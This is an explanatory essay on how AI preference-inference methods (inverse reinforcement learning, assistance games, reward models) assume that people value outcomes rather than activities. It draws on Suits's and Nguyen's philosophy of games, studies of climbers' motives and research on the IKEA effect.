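# Inferring what people want when they value the activity and not only its result

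## How AI systems infer what people want

Preference inference is the area of AI research that studies how to work out what a person wants from evidence such as their behaviour, requests and ratings. AI systems need these methods because people rarely state their aims in full. Most of the methods assume that a person wants some result and puts up with the effort of getting it. This assumption fits commuting or filing a tax return much better than it fits an activity the person enjoys.

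Joe Edelman, writing for Meaning Labs, imagines an AI that watches him make coffee and tries to infer what he wants. He smells the beans, packs the ground coffee carefully into a Moka pot (a stovetop coffee maker) and whistles while he adjusts the flame. A human onlooker might well conclude that he enjoys making the coffee as well as drinking it, but Edelman objects that the standard methods give the smelling and whistling no special weight. A machine that has a cup ready when he comes downstairs would help him if he only wants coffee, but it would deprive him of something he enjoys if he wants to make it himself.

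### The value of doing something oneself

The pleasure at the stove is an example of process value, the worth an activity has for the person doing it, apart from its result. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of which tasks people would hand over to AI agents, uses the phrase "experiential value of human involvement" for much the same thing. Edelman's coffee would be worth drinking whoever made it, and the making adds further value, which is called added value. For a mountaineer who would see no point in reaching the summit by helicopter, the result is worth having only if she reaches it in the accepted way, which is called conditional value. An outcome-only model, which represents a person as valuing end results and counts all effort as a drawback, leaves out both added and conditional value.

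People can also care how a thing gets done for reasons other than valuing the activity itself, and the two can look the same to an observer. A student who works through exercises by hand, when software could solve them, may be thinking only of next month's exam. The work is then a means to a later result, and a model based only on outcomes can represent it if the model covers a long enough period. A rough test is whether the student would drop the exercises if they could gain the skill overnight without them. Many people have both motives, and *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* lists learning, creativity and communication among the activities that may matter in themselves.

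Caring about fair procedure is different from valuing an activity. A defendant wants the court to hear both sides, and a losing candidate can accept a count that officials carried out properly. Both care about how an institution treats people, but neither has to enjoy the procedure or help run it. AI developers also use the term "process supervision" for grading the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. This grades the model's process rather than the user's, so a model can reason flawlessly and still spoil a puzzle for someone who wanted to solve it alone.

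### States, actions and rewards

Formal work on preferences usually starts from a decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, reduces goal-directed behaviour to states, actions and rewards. At each step the agent observes the state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. It tries to maximise its total reward over time. In Edelman's kitchen the state would include where the beans are, how hot the water is and whether there is coffee in the cup. The actions would include grinding and packing, and also smelling and whistling.

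A reward function takes in a state, an action or a whole history and returns a number that represents how much the agent wants it. For a robot in a maze, the textbook suggests a reward of −1 for every time step before escape, so that the robot learns to get out quickly. For chess, it suggests +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The general advice is that a reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", because a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. But this advice is for an engineer setting a task for a machine. When the reward function has to describe what a person wants, the way a result is achieved may be part of what they want.

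### From behaviour to a reward function

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The method takes a record of what someone did and a description of the environment, and produces a reward function under which that behaviour makes sense. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe Google Maps as the largest published real-world use they know of. Its developers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

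Real people do not behave optimally, so many methods assume that they choose well only most of the time. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the most common version of this noisy-choice rule, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

Here c is an option, E[U(c)] is the value the person expects from it, and P(c) is the probability that the person chooses it. The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably the person picks the option with higher expected value. At β = 0 the choice is completely random, and as β grows the person becomes nearly certain to choose the best option.

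Suppose that a cup of coffee is worth 10 points to a man and that each action needed to make it subtracts 1 point. A pod machine needs two actions and a Moka pot needs eight, so the pod machine is worth 8 points and the pot 2. Under the rule, the probability that he chooses the pot is 1/(1 + exp(6β)), which is 50 per cent at β = 0, about 35 per cent at β = 0.1, about 5 per cent at β = 0.5 and about 0.25 per cent at β = 1. An observer who assumes these rewards are correct and sees him choose the pot every morning can only conclude that his β is low, meaning that he is bad at getting what he wants.

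Economists interpret the same formula more charitably. In the models that Rawat and Rust describe, the person always takes the best option, and the apparent noise comes from "preference shocks" that the person can see and the observer cannot. An apparent error may therefore reflect a reason the observer doesn't know about. However, the standard version draws these shocks at random with an average of zero, so they can represent a passing whim but not a settled fondness for the Moka pot, which has to go into the reward function itself.

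### Assistance games and reward models

A robot can learn from someone's morning behaviour that the person wants coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee for itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem with the assistance game, in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot uses the human's actions and a prior, which is a set of starting beliefs about what the human might want. Solving the game produces a policy, a rule for what the robot should do next given what has happened so far. Because the robot does not know the reward function, both do better if the robot learns about it during the game and the human teaches the robot.

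*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) is a large recent example, in which an assistant learns to help people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the human sees the blueprint. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns +1 and each incorrect one −1, whichever player makes it. The researchers measured success by how much of the house got finished and how few actions the human needed. With a simulated human, the assistant cut the human's actions from about 245 to 179. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions, and they rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper.

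Those ratings are fair evidence that people welcome help when they have to copy someone else's house. Someone building their own house in Minecraft for fun might see having fewer actions to take as a loss, but the experiment's reward function gives the same score whether the player welcomes the help or not.

To build a reward model, developers ask people which of several responses from an assistant they prefer. The model learns from these comparisons to score new responses, and the developers then train the assistant to produce responses that score highly. The noisy-choice rule applies here too, so the larger the gap between the scores of two responses, the more likely a rater is to choose the higher-scoring one. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the conversations raters compare differ only in the assistant's last message. The score therefore applies to that message and not to what the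 user does with it afterwards. A rater can still prefer a hint to a full solution, so the score may reflect some process value if the rater thinks of it.

### Where the outcome assumption enters

The simplest outcome-only model rewards reaching an end state and penalizes everything before it. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) does this in a model of how people infer one another's goals. A figure moves through a simple maze towards one of several marked places. Every move carries a small penalty until the figure arrives, and standing still carries the same penalty as a step, to reflect a desire for continual progress. The model then scores each possible goal by Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of the goal by the probability of the observed moves if that were the goal. These penalties are reasonable for people crossing a room to fetch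 something, but they leave the model unable to represent someone who is walking for pleasure.

Technical convenience also biases these systems towards results. Many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so an algorithm needs a way to choose between them. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell used a penalty that encourages rewards to be non-zero in only a few states. Such a penalty tends to favour a single reward for the result, such as a full cup, over many small rewards along the way.

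*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives a more principled argument, proving that a learned reward must depend only on states if it is to keep producing the right behaviour however the workings of the environment change. For example, a reward for turning the left-hand knob is useless in a kitchen where that knob controls a different burner, but a reward for hot coffee still works. This is an advantage, but the method recovers the true reward only if that reward depends only on states, and a theorem about transfer between environments can't establish whether people care only about states.

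An AI system can also treat effort as evidence that a person values the result. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* describes a way to infer preferences from how a person has left their surroundings, on the assumption that people would not have made the effort unless they valued the outcome. A system using this method would infer from a finished jigsaw that its owner wanted it finished, though the owner may have mainly wanted to do the puzzle.

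Requests also introduce the assumption that only the result matters, because people usually phrase them as deliverables. "Get me some coffee" names a product but not what the speaker hopes to do personally. For this reason, Edelman thinks stated goals are a worse guide to what people want than observed behaviour. In his view, a goal given to a machine is always a step towards something the person wants to do, and the person always leaves that part out. "Always" seems too strong, since people can ask for a hint or a lesson. Still, the omission easily carries over to chatbots. To extend assistance games to them, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest collecting written task descriptions and having a second language model judge whether the task is complete by the end of the conversation.

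The mathematics doesn't require any of this, because the textbook definition of reward already allows it to depend on the action as well as the state. In the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the reward is R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state, aᴴ and aᴿ are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ stands for what the human wants. This reward can be higher when the human packs the pot than when the robot does. The Google Maps model allows for scenery, which is a feature of the journey rather than the destination. Even a reward that depends only on states can reflect process value if the state includes a record of how the coffee came about, though the designer has to add that record deliberately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that ordinary reward functions cannot easily express preferences that extend over time, such as the wish to keep a promise, unless the designer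 builds the relevant history into the state. The mountaineer's summit presents the same difficulty, because its worth depends on how she got there.

The assumption therefore comes from what modellers choose to reward and from their priors. They cannot avoid having some prior. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) point out that the same behaviour can reflect costly actions with a rewarding outcome, rewarding actions with a costly outcome, or actions and an outcome that are both rewarding. They propose that people assume costly actions and rewarding outcomes by default, and turn to the other explanations when the default cannot account for the behaviour.

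In the coffee example, an observer who gives no probability to the man valuing the steps will never infer that he does, however often he uses the Moka pot. Suppose instead that the observer starts with a 1 per cent chance that each of the eight steps adds 1 point for him rather than subtracting 1. If that is true, the pot is worth 18 points to him and the pod machine 8, and at β = 0.5 he would choose the pot more than 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent under the outcome-only hypothesis. After seeing him use the pot once, the observer should raise that probability from 1 per cent to about 17 per cent, and after a second morning to about 82 per cent.

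Researchers can easily overlook the hypothesis that people value an activity and not only its result. Baker and colleagues say their framework can also describe golf, with a cost of 1 for each shot and rational players who try to keep their scores low. This describes the scoring correctly, but it does not explain why a player who wants the ball in the hole doesn't carry it there by hand. The philosopher Bernard Suits developed his definition of games to answer this kind of puzzle.

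## Games as obstacles that players choose

Bernard Suits argued that golfers are sensible not to carry the ball to the hole, given what they are trying to do. In *The Elements of Sport* (1973), he broke game-playing down into a goal, means, rules and an attitude, and he used the same definition in his book *The Grasshopper* (1978).

### Suits's definition

The prelusory goal is the outcome that players try to bring about, described without reference to the rules. ("Lusory" comes from *ludus*, the Latin for game.) In golf, the goal is to have the ball in the hole, and in boxing, it is to have the opponent down for a count of ten. A boxer could achieve this by shooting his opponent, but he would not win the match. Suits therefore distinguishes the prelusory goal from winning, which requires reaching that goal by permitted means.

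Constitutive rules make a game possible by forbidding more efficient means of achieving its aim. A footballer, for example, may use her head or feet to get the ball into the goal, but not her hands. Rules of skill, such as keeping one's eye on the ball, are different because a golfer who breaks them is still playing golf, only badly. A golfer who carries the ball to the hole has stopped playing. There is no game if the rules forbid nothing, and they forbid too much if they make the aim impossible to achieve, as when runners must stay on the track but the finish line is off it.

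Players accept such rules just because doing so makes the activity possible, and Suits calls this the lusory attitude. He illustrates it with two travellers going from A to C. Smith wants to hear a concert at C and is annoyed by a rule against taking the quickest route, through B, so he asks Jones to sign a petition against it. Jones refuses because he is racing Robinson to C by a route that avoids B, and abolishing the rule would ruin the race. Suits summarizes his definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

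A marathon runner's prelusory goal is to get past the finish line before the others, the permitted means is running the course, and the constitutive rules exclude short cuts and vehicles. According to Suits, a long-distance runner can truthfully say that her purpose is to cross the line first, to win, or to take part in the race. She could achieve only the first of these by taking a taxi. In *Games and the art of agency*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen points out that we know runners don't much care about being at that particular point in space because they refuse to take one. The finish therefore has conditional value for the runner, as the summit does for the mountaineer.

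### Efficiency and the reasons for giving it up

In *What Is a Game?*, Suits (1967) contrasts games with "technical activity", in which a person looks for the most efficient available means to a goal. A commuter who needs to reach the same spot as a runner is engaged in technical activity, and she will take a taxi if it is quickest.

Players also try to be efficient, which complicates the contrast. The runner paces herself and looks for the shortest legal line around each bend. Suits saw that this threatened his account. If the aim of golf is to sink the ball in the fewest strokes, a golf club is not an inefficient tool, since nobody can make a stroke without one. Golf then looks like technical activity, much as it does in the model of Baker and colleagues. Suits's solution is to distinguish two ends, getting a ball into a hole and winning at golf. Using a club is an inefficient way to achieve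 the first, but the restriction to clubs is what makes the second possible. A golfer can therefore be highly efficient at trying to win while using an inefficient way to get the ball into the hole.

People also give up efficient means for reasons that have nothing to do with games. A runner might avoid cutting across the infield because someone has buried land mines there. In one of Suits's examples, a man could save a sleeping colleague by shooting the attacker, but he believes killing is wrong, so he tries to wrestle the weapon away. He is not playing a game, because he has a reason for the restriction beyond the activity it makes possible. If he had no objection to killing and put the gun aside only to see whether he could manage without it, Suits would say he was playing a game.

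An offer of help can show whether someone values an activity or only its result. Suits imagines a man in a labyrinth with paper walls that he does not want to damage. If the man only wants to get out, he will accept a lift in a friend's helicopter, but he will decline it if he wants to find his own way through. He could take the same route through the passages in both cases, so an observer would learn more about his aim from his answer to the friend than from watching him walk.

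### Striving play and achievement play

Suits's definition doesn't explain why people want to play. He suggests that games let them use abilities they have little or no chance to use in ordinary life. For example, someone who likes to run competitively could wait until she happened to be late for a bus, but if she left home late on purpose so that she had to race to catch it, she would have invented a game.

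Nguyen distinguishes two motives for playing games. In achievement play, a person plays for the sake of winning or of what winning brings. In striving play, a person tries to win for the sake of the struggle, which he defines as any attempt to overcome an obstacle, even an easy one. The same person can have both motives. For example, someone might play poker both for the money and for the enjoyment of the contest.

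The distinction between achievement and striving players is separate from the one between intrinsic value, which something has for its own sake, and extrinsic value, which it has because of what it leads to. An achievement player may want victory for itself or for the prize money, and a striving player may run marathons for the love of running or to stay healthy. The runner who wants to stay healthy counts as a striving player because she can get what she wants even if she finishes last.

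Striving play is broader than process value, because a striver may need the activity only as a means to something else. A person who runs only for her health, for example, would presumably stop if a pill did the same job. A refusal to cheat does not show that someone is a striver. An achievement player, who wants to win, will also refuse to take a taxi to the finish line, because arriving by taxi would not be a win. Only a person who wants something separable from winning, such as the trophy, has a reason to cheat.

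### Goals that players take up and drop

Striving play requires people to care about things that do not matter to them outside the game. Nguyen describes friends opening a new board game and learning from the rules that whoever collects the most green tokens wins. None of them cared about green tokens beforehand. During the game, the prospect of stealing someone's pile can make them sweat. Afterwards they sweep the tokens into a plastic bag and lose interest. Nguyen calls such a goal a disposable end, meaning one that a person takes up sincerely for a while and then drops.

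This is easy to explain for an achievement player, because she wants to win games and needs green tokens to win tonight's game. A striver drops her interest in winning as well as her interest in the tokens.

Nguyen argues that this works only if the striver stops thinking about why she is playing. A friend's ten-year-old son was beating his father at Monopoly and enjoying it so much that he kept offering him cash to prolong the game. If only the contest matters, this is reasonable, and so is passing up a checkmate in an untimed game of chess. But a player who had to worry about winning too soon could hardly become absorbed in a desperate fight. Nguyen concludes that an absorbed striver temporarily treats winning as something like a final end, meaning something a person wants for its own sake. Her larger purpose stays in the background, but it can still lead her to stop playing if a fire alarm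 goes off or nobody is having fun.

Nguyen has two main arguments that people really do play this way. The first comes from his own life. He and his wife took up racquetball for their health and enjoyment. Suppose they are evenly matched and a professional offers free lessons to him alone. Lessons would help him win, so an achievement player should accept them. But he thinks he could sensibly refuse, because lopsided matches would be no fun. Refusing the lessons while still trying wholeheartedly to win on court makes sense if he wants to win only for the sake of a good match.

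Nguyen says refusing the lessons can be reasonable only if striving play is possible. This is too strong, since a man who loved winning might refuse them out of kindness, or because he feared his wife would give up the game. Still, striving play is a simple explanation of a choice most people would easily understand.

His second argument is less open to such alternatives. "Stupid games" are fun only if the players try to win, but the best part is failing. In Twister, players try to keep their balance, and everyone laughs when they collapse in a heap. In Bag On Your Head, players stumble around with paper bags on their heads, trying to pull off one another's bags. Players who lose their bags are out, and they try not to laugh while they wait for the last player wearing one to notice they have won. Failure in these games is funny only if the attempt was sincere, so players have to want to succeed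 during the game even though they came for something else.

Philosophers disagree about what makes striving worthwhile. Hurka (2021), in *How Much Are Games Like Art?*, holds that games are valuable mainly because they are difficult, and doing difficult things well is an achievement. Nguyen emphasises the aesthetic experience of one's own activity, such as a climber's sense that a movement was exactly right for the rock. He particularly values a player's feeling that their abilities only just match the task. Hurka objects that a novice on an easy climb can have this feeling as fully as an expert on a hard one, which would leave the novice no reason to improve.

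Nguyen (2021), in *The opacity of play*, sees it as an advantage that novices can have the experience too. He is a middling climber who does not expect to improve much, and he can have that experience on routes a world-class athlete would use as a warm-up. The disagreement matters to anyone choosing a challenge for someone else. On Hurka's view, a harder climb is generally better if the climber can manage it, while on Nguyen's, an easier one may suit the climber just as well.

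### Games that do not fit the definition

Suits thought his definition covered all games, but some games seem to have no obstacles. Nguyen's examples are *Fiasco*, a tabletop role-playing game in which players tell a story about a con job going wrong, and *The Stanley Parable*, a computer game that is entirely narrative. Nguyen accepts that such cases show the definition is incomplete. He thinks Suits described one form of play, the play of challenges, and that make-believe is another.

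Other games may lack a goal. Millgram (2023), in *Coverage Shortfalls at the Library of Agency*, compares the creative mode of *Minecraft* to virtual Lego. He suggests that people play with it as they would with a toy and call it a game mostly by commercial convention. In their house-building experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues added a goal by giving the human player a blueprint to copy. Without a blueprint, a player in creative mode may have no fixed result in mind for an assistant to infer.

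*On the Concept of a Game* argues that Suits's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for something to be a game. The lusory attitude seems especially open to challenge. Suits's 1967 version requires that the "sole reason" for accepting the limits be to make the activity possible. A girl whose school forces her to run cross-country may keep to the course only because she fears detention. By this standard she is not playing a game, even if she comes first. This is awkward for an account of how people use the word "game", but much less so for working out what she wants, because her obedience to the rules is no evidence that she values the run.

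The definition also doesn't specify how much a game matters to its players. Suits describes a golfer, George, whose devotion to golf has left his wife and six children destitute. Suits argues that golf is still a game for George, though it has taken over his life and some people would say it has become a way of life instead. An unnecessary obstacle can therefore matter more to someone than almost anything else, so an observer should not assume that someone cares little about a game because they could stop playing at any time.

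### How absorbed players really are

Nguyen's account of striving has met more resistance than his use of Suits. Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, agrees that players sometimes shut out their ordinary concerns, but she thinks this is relatively rare. In her experience, even skilled and engaged players keep paying attention to how the others feel, and this affects which moves appeal to them. She adds that players who become completely absorbed may have slipped into achievement play.

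Nguyen's *The opacity of play* answers several philosophers who raise similar doubts. William Morgan says that in racquetball he gives opponents the benefit of the doubt on close serves and avoids exploiting their weaknesses too much. Adrian Currie imagines a rich guest who dislikes the silliness of Bag On Your Head and offers a collection of Fabergé eggs to the winner of the next round. The players would become serious and the game would stop being fun. If strivers were already trying as hard as achievement players, a prize should not make this difference.

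Nguyen replies that he only meant to show that total absorption is possible. He thinks it is most common in settings such as chess tournaments and the Olympics, and he accepts that much everyday play is less absorbed. He also describes a "flickering" player, who concentrates on winning for most of the game but occasionally steps back to check how things are going. Such a player might notice that a beginner has made a disastrous opening mistake, decide not to exploit it, and go back to playing hard under that extra restriction.

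This description of a board-game evening is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test because it allows for both complete absorption and frequent interruptions. Camp and Nguyen both rely on their own experience of play, which cannot show how common each pattern is.

Nguyen (2023), in *Games Unlike Life*, focuses more on what happens when the game ends. Players can still care about a friend while competing against them, but they normally stop wanting to beat that friend once the game is over. He recalls fetching cushions for a friend with a bad back while plotting to wreck the friend's position on the board.

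A player's interest in winning can extend beyond the game. *In Defense of Wasting Time* (Kalman 2022), a review of Nguyen's book on games, mentions sore losers and the college footballer whose scholarship depends on a match. Hurka adds that many strivers want to perform under pressure, and that most people feel serious pressure only when something outside the game is at stake, such as money or a career. These strivers want a feature of the struggle, but they can get it only by caring about winning in a way that outlasts the game. Nguyen allows for mixed motives, so he can accept such players, but their interest in winning is not fully disposable.

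Players can also find it hard to stop. *Agential layering, the absurd and the grind in game-playing* (Ryall, 2021) describes people who keep playing a game while wondering whether it is worth the effort. Nguyen says he has switched off the computer game *Civilization IV*, cursed himself for the wasted hours and immediately started it again. He considers playing a little too long a normal effect of absorption, but he thinks relapses like this one may amount to addiction. Long hours of play are therefore weak evidence that someone values the activity.

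### Whether disposable ends are real

Nguyen argues that strivers do want to win and are not just pretending to. A con man who pretends to love a millionaire is guided by his real aim, so he will damage his victim's confidence if that makes the money easier to get. A striver's moves are aimed at winning. Striving also differs from make-believe. Children who imagine that tree stumps are bears run towards more stumps, which nobody escaping from bears would do, whereas a chess player who wants to win does what winning requires.

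Another objection is that a striver's desire to win isn't real, because she takes it on for its usefulness. Nguyen discusses an example of Millgram's in which a car salesman takes a pill that makes him want a moon-roof, because real enthusiasm will help him sell cars. He later loses the job and gets the chance to buy a car at a discount. Millgram thinks the salesman will not pay extra for the moon-roof, since he never had any reason to think it worth having, and concludes that his desire was never real. Nguyen replies that the salesman benefits just from having the desire, while the striver benefits only by acting on it, because there is no struggle unless she tries to win.

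Camp does not think this defeats the pretence view. Its defenders can accept everything Nguyen says about how strivers feel and act, and add that caring about the win is part of the pretence. Their explanation is also simpler, because it does not require a second, temporary agent inside the player. Camp herself, however, prefers to call the goal genuine.

Ferrero (2021), in *Games and The Fluidity of Layered Agency*, defends disposable ends by showing how ordinary they are. A walker who cannot see her team behind a mountain has to make getting around the mountain her aim for now, which gives that aim a temporary "finality". Games differ in that the player adopts the temporary aim for the sake of pursuing it, and Ferrero considers the worry that noticing this could weaken the player's commitment to the aim.

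This disagreement matters little for predicting behaviour. The striver will try to win tonight and have no use for green tokens tomorrow, whether her desire is real or pretended.

### What an observer can tell

The harder problem for an observer is telling strivers from achievement players. Stephanie Patridge, another commentator, notes that on Nguyen's account a fully absorbed striver and an achievement player should behave identically during the game. Nguyen agrees and says the difference may show only in what they do outside it. Patridge gives the example of a professional athlete who quits while still winning because the sport is no longer enjoyable, which someone who cared only about winning would have no reason to do.

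Smaller choices can also be informative. In *Games Unlike Life*, Nguyen imagines finding a strategy guide to a game he plays with friends. Reading it in secret would help him win more games but make them duller, so a striver should not read it. If everyone read it, the game might become richer, and a striver would have a good reason to share it.

Training is more ambiguous because games such as chess and Go become more interesting as players improve. A striver may take lessons for that reason, while an achievement player may take the same lessons to win. The observer would need to know more, such as whether the person then looks for stronger opponents or keeps beating the old ones.

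Even people who share a hobby can misunderstand each other's reasons for doing it. Nguyen once overheard two fly fishers arguing in a shop. One used only dry flies, which float on the surface, and the other also used sinking flies because they catch more fish. The second angler thought it was irrational not to switch, since the goal of fishing is to catch fish. The first enjoyed fishing more with dry flies, even on days when he caught nothing. Nguyen thought the second angler had confused the goal of the game with the purpose of playing it.

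The purpose can also vary between people and change over time. At a climbing gym, one person may repeat a route to improve her footwork, another to show off, and a third because the movement feels graceful. Halfway through the afternoon, the first may find that she now climbs it for that feeling too. All three are trying to reach the top, and a record of their climbs may show only that. Similarly, an assistant that relied on a record of Nguyen's racquetball matches would conclude that he wants to win and sign him up for the lessons.

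## Why people choose the harder way in crafts, sport and hobbies

Crafts fit Suits's definition of a game only in part. Like a golfer, a hobbyist who builds a chair without her power saw takes on an unnecessary obstacle. But unlike a ball in a hole, the chair is useful, and it would be worth having even if it came from a shop.

### The chair and the summit

Suppose a new chair is worth 10 points to a woodworker and making it is worth another 4. If a friend gives her a chair, she gets the 10 points but misses the 4 points of added value. The summit's value to the mountaineer is conditional on climbing it, so reaching it by helicopter is worth nothing to her.

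People often disagree about what counts as the accepted way. Reynolds (1978), in *Because it's there — and all that*, observed that climbing writers were by then discussing ethics, meaning which methods of ascent are acceptable, almost as much as why people climb. Danger can also be part of the accepted way. *A Plea for Risk* argues that the risks of mountaineering help to justify it, which implies that a perfectly safe route to the same summit could be worth less.

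Conditional value doesn't require enjoyment. A mountaineer may hate every step and still think that reaching the summit counts only if they climb it. By contrast, a woodworker who finds added value in the work itself has a reason to spend an afternoon at the bench even if the chair turns out badly.

One person can hold both kinds of value. The American Alpine Club's *Psychological Aspects of Mountaineering* observes that some climbers are indifferent to scenery, but that skill in climbing need not spoil a person's enjoyment of scenery. Suppose a climber values the view from the top at 3 points, the climbing itself at 4, and having climbed all the way to the top at 5. A helicopter ride gives her 3 points, turning back just below the top gives her 4, and a completed climb gives her 12. If she refuses the helicopter, an observer learns that she wants more than the view, but not whether she wants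 the climbing or the completed ascent. Her mood after bad weather forces her to turn back is better evidence of which she wants.

### Difficulty, standards and activities without an end

Philosophers have given several accounts of why the harder way might be worth choosing. In her 2015 book *Achievement*, Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement consists of a difficult process and a product that the person competently brings about. She measures difficulty by the effort required and attributes much of an achievement's value to the exercise of will and reason. On this view, a chair cut by hand can be a greater achievement than an identical one made by machine.

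Woodworkers sharpen their chisels, even though working with a blunt one would take more effort. This is an objection to the view that effort makes the work valuable. Bradford can reply that a blunt tool adds strain without requiring more thought or competence, but if so, effort alone is a poor guide to what the woodworker wants.

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) describes a practice as a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. MacIntyre counts chess and architecture as practices, but not bricklaying. His example is a child who plays chess only because an adult pays him in sweets, with extra sweets for winning. While the child plays only for sweets, he has every reason to cheat. He may later come to care about the strategic imagination that chess demands, and then he would defeat only himself by cheating. MacIntyre calls rewards of this second kind internal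 goods, because people can get them only through that practice or others like it. Sweets, money and fame are external goods.

A furniture maker who cares about internal goods wants sharp tools and cuts joints properly even where nobody will see them. MacIntyre adds that people who lack experience of a practice are poor judges of its internal goods, which is a problem for an outside observer trying to infer what someone values. His account also depends on shared traditions, so it doesn't help much with a private habit such as whistling over a Moka pot.

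In his 2017 book *Midlife*, Kieran Setiya distinguishes telic from atelic activities, and neither difficulty nor tradition is essential to his account. A telic activity, such as walking home, aims at an end point. Going for a walk is atelic because the walker can stop but never finishes it. Setiya worries that succeeding at a telic activity also removes it from your life. A woodworker is usually doing both kinds of activity, since she will finish the chair she is making but cannot finish woodworking. This explains why she starts another chair when she already has enough, but it explains less well why she would choose a difficult design over an easy one.

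These accounts predict different reactions to a new tool. Suppose a jig, which holds the wood in place, makes perfect joints easy. The jig removes some of the difficulty that Bradford values. MacIntyre's furniture maker might welcome it if it frees her for finer work, and someone who simply likes being at the bench will hardly mind as long as there is more to build.

### Mountaineering as a problem for economists

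Economists can represent a love of climbing as a high utility, a number for how much a person wants something, but it is harder to say what that number stands for. *Because It Is There* (Loewenstein, 1999) used mountaineering to challenge the idea that people choose things for the pleasure of consuming them. The market-research site Greenbook summarises the difficulty by saying that climbers put up with "unrelenting misery", including hunger, exhaustion and the risk of frostbite, and that many die.

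Loewenstein drew on climbers' own writing to propose that they want to prove something about themselves, finish what they have started, master a challenge and find meaning. Only some of these motives involve valuing the climbing itself. For example, a climber who hates leaving things unfinished may push on through a storm without valuing any of the climb.

Climbers' books are a doubtful source on climbers' motives, since they come from people who survived and wanted an audience. In *The Psychological Utility of Mountaineering*, Thackray complains that climbers explain why they climb in romantic language about conquest and closeness to nature, which captures little of what they feel.

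Interviews suggest something similar. *Why Some Adventurers Chase Danger to Find Meaning* (University of Mississippi, 2025) describes a study in which Christopher Newman and colleagues interviewed eight people who had attempted to climb Mount Rainier in Washington State. The climbers enjoyed the preparation, the teamwork and what they learned about themselves. Walton College's *Why do consumers risk their lives to climb mountains* also reports that climbers get most of their satisfaction from things other than the summit, such as months of training and pride in managing danger.

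Eight interviews are too few to show how common such motives are. About a quarter of the climbers on Newman's expedition never reached the top, and anyone who turns back has a reason to decide that the summit was not their main goal. Other climbers may care mainly about the summit and the admiration it brings. *The Summits of Modern Man by Peter H. Hansen*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, quotes a complaint about people on Everest who have paid $65,000 and do not know how to put on crampons (ice spikes for boots).

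The evidence shows that people knowingly choose hardship when they could take an easier holiday, so comfort cannot be all they want. It does not show how much they value the climb itself or having done it.

### The IKEA effect

Experiments can separate some of these motives by having some people make an object and giving others the same object ready-made. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011), in *The IKEA effect*, asked some participants to assemble a plain black storage box and others to inspect one that was already built. All 52 then bid for their box with real money. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price. Since the bid did not set the price, nobody gained by bidding less than the box was worth to them. Builders bid 78 cents on average and the others 48 cents.

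In a second experiment, people who had folded a paper frog or crane bid 23 cents for it, while others bid only 5 cents for the same origami. Outsiders bid 27 cents for origami by experienced folders, only slightly more than the builders bid for their own work.

The remaining experiments tested whether people have to finish building something to value it more. In one, 118 students received small Lego sets and bid on their own set and a partner's. Those who had built their sets bid 84 cents for their own and 42 cents for the partner's. Those who had built their sets and then taken them apart bid 43 and 29 cents, and the gap was not statistically significant. In the other, 39 people worked on storage boxes. Those who had to stop two steps before the end bid 59 cents, while those who finished bid $1.46.

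These results are weaker evidence that people value the process than they first appear. If participants had been paying for the pleasure of building, a Lego set in pieces should still have appealed to them, because they could take it home and build it again. They seem to have paid extra for a finished object that they had made. The researchers also decided who would build, so the bids cannot show whether anyone would have chosen to.

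One rival explanation is effort justification, the tendency to value something more to make sense of the trouble it took. In an experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, women who went through a more embarrassing initiation later liked a dull discussion group more. If this explains the IKEA effect, more work should produce more attachment. Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood tested this in *When and how does labour lead to love?* with 128 children aged five and six, who stuck either five or ten pieces onto a foam monster. The children then divided gold coins between toys to show what each was worth. They preferred their own monster to an identical one, but the amount of work made no difference. Marsh and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have found the task too much fun for it to count as effort.

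People also tend to overvalue what they own. *Owning leads to valuing* (2022) combined 26 samples and found an effect of about 0.57 standard deviations without any labour. Norton and colleagues had some evidence against ownership as the explanation, since the people who took their Lego apart had handled it for longer and still bid less. Marsh and colleagues told another 64 children that their monsters had to stay on the museum wall, and the children still preferred the ones they had made. However, a child can feel that a monster is hers even if she can't take it home, and *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) found that feeling ownership helped explain the effect in adults.

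Pelled (2023), in *When labor leads to persuasion*, pooled 45 studies and found that people valued things more when they had built them, by 0.57 standard deviations, or 0.38 after a correction for unpublished results. The effect was larger in studies where building produced a stronger sense of ownership, and Pelled suggests that effort may matter mainly because it creates that feeling. However, Brunner, Gamm and Mill (2022), in *MyPortfolio*, ran a preregistered investment experiment in which people felt more attached to portfolios they had built themselves but did not value them more highly or trade them differently.

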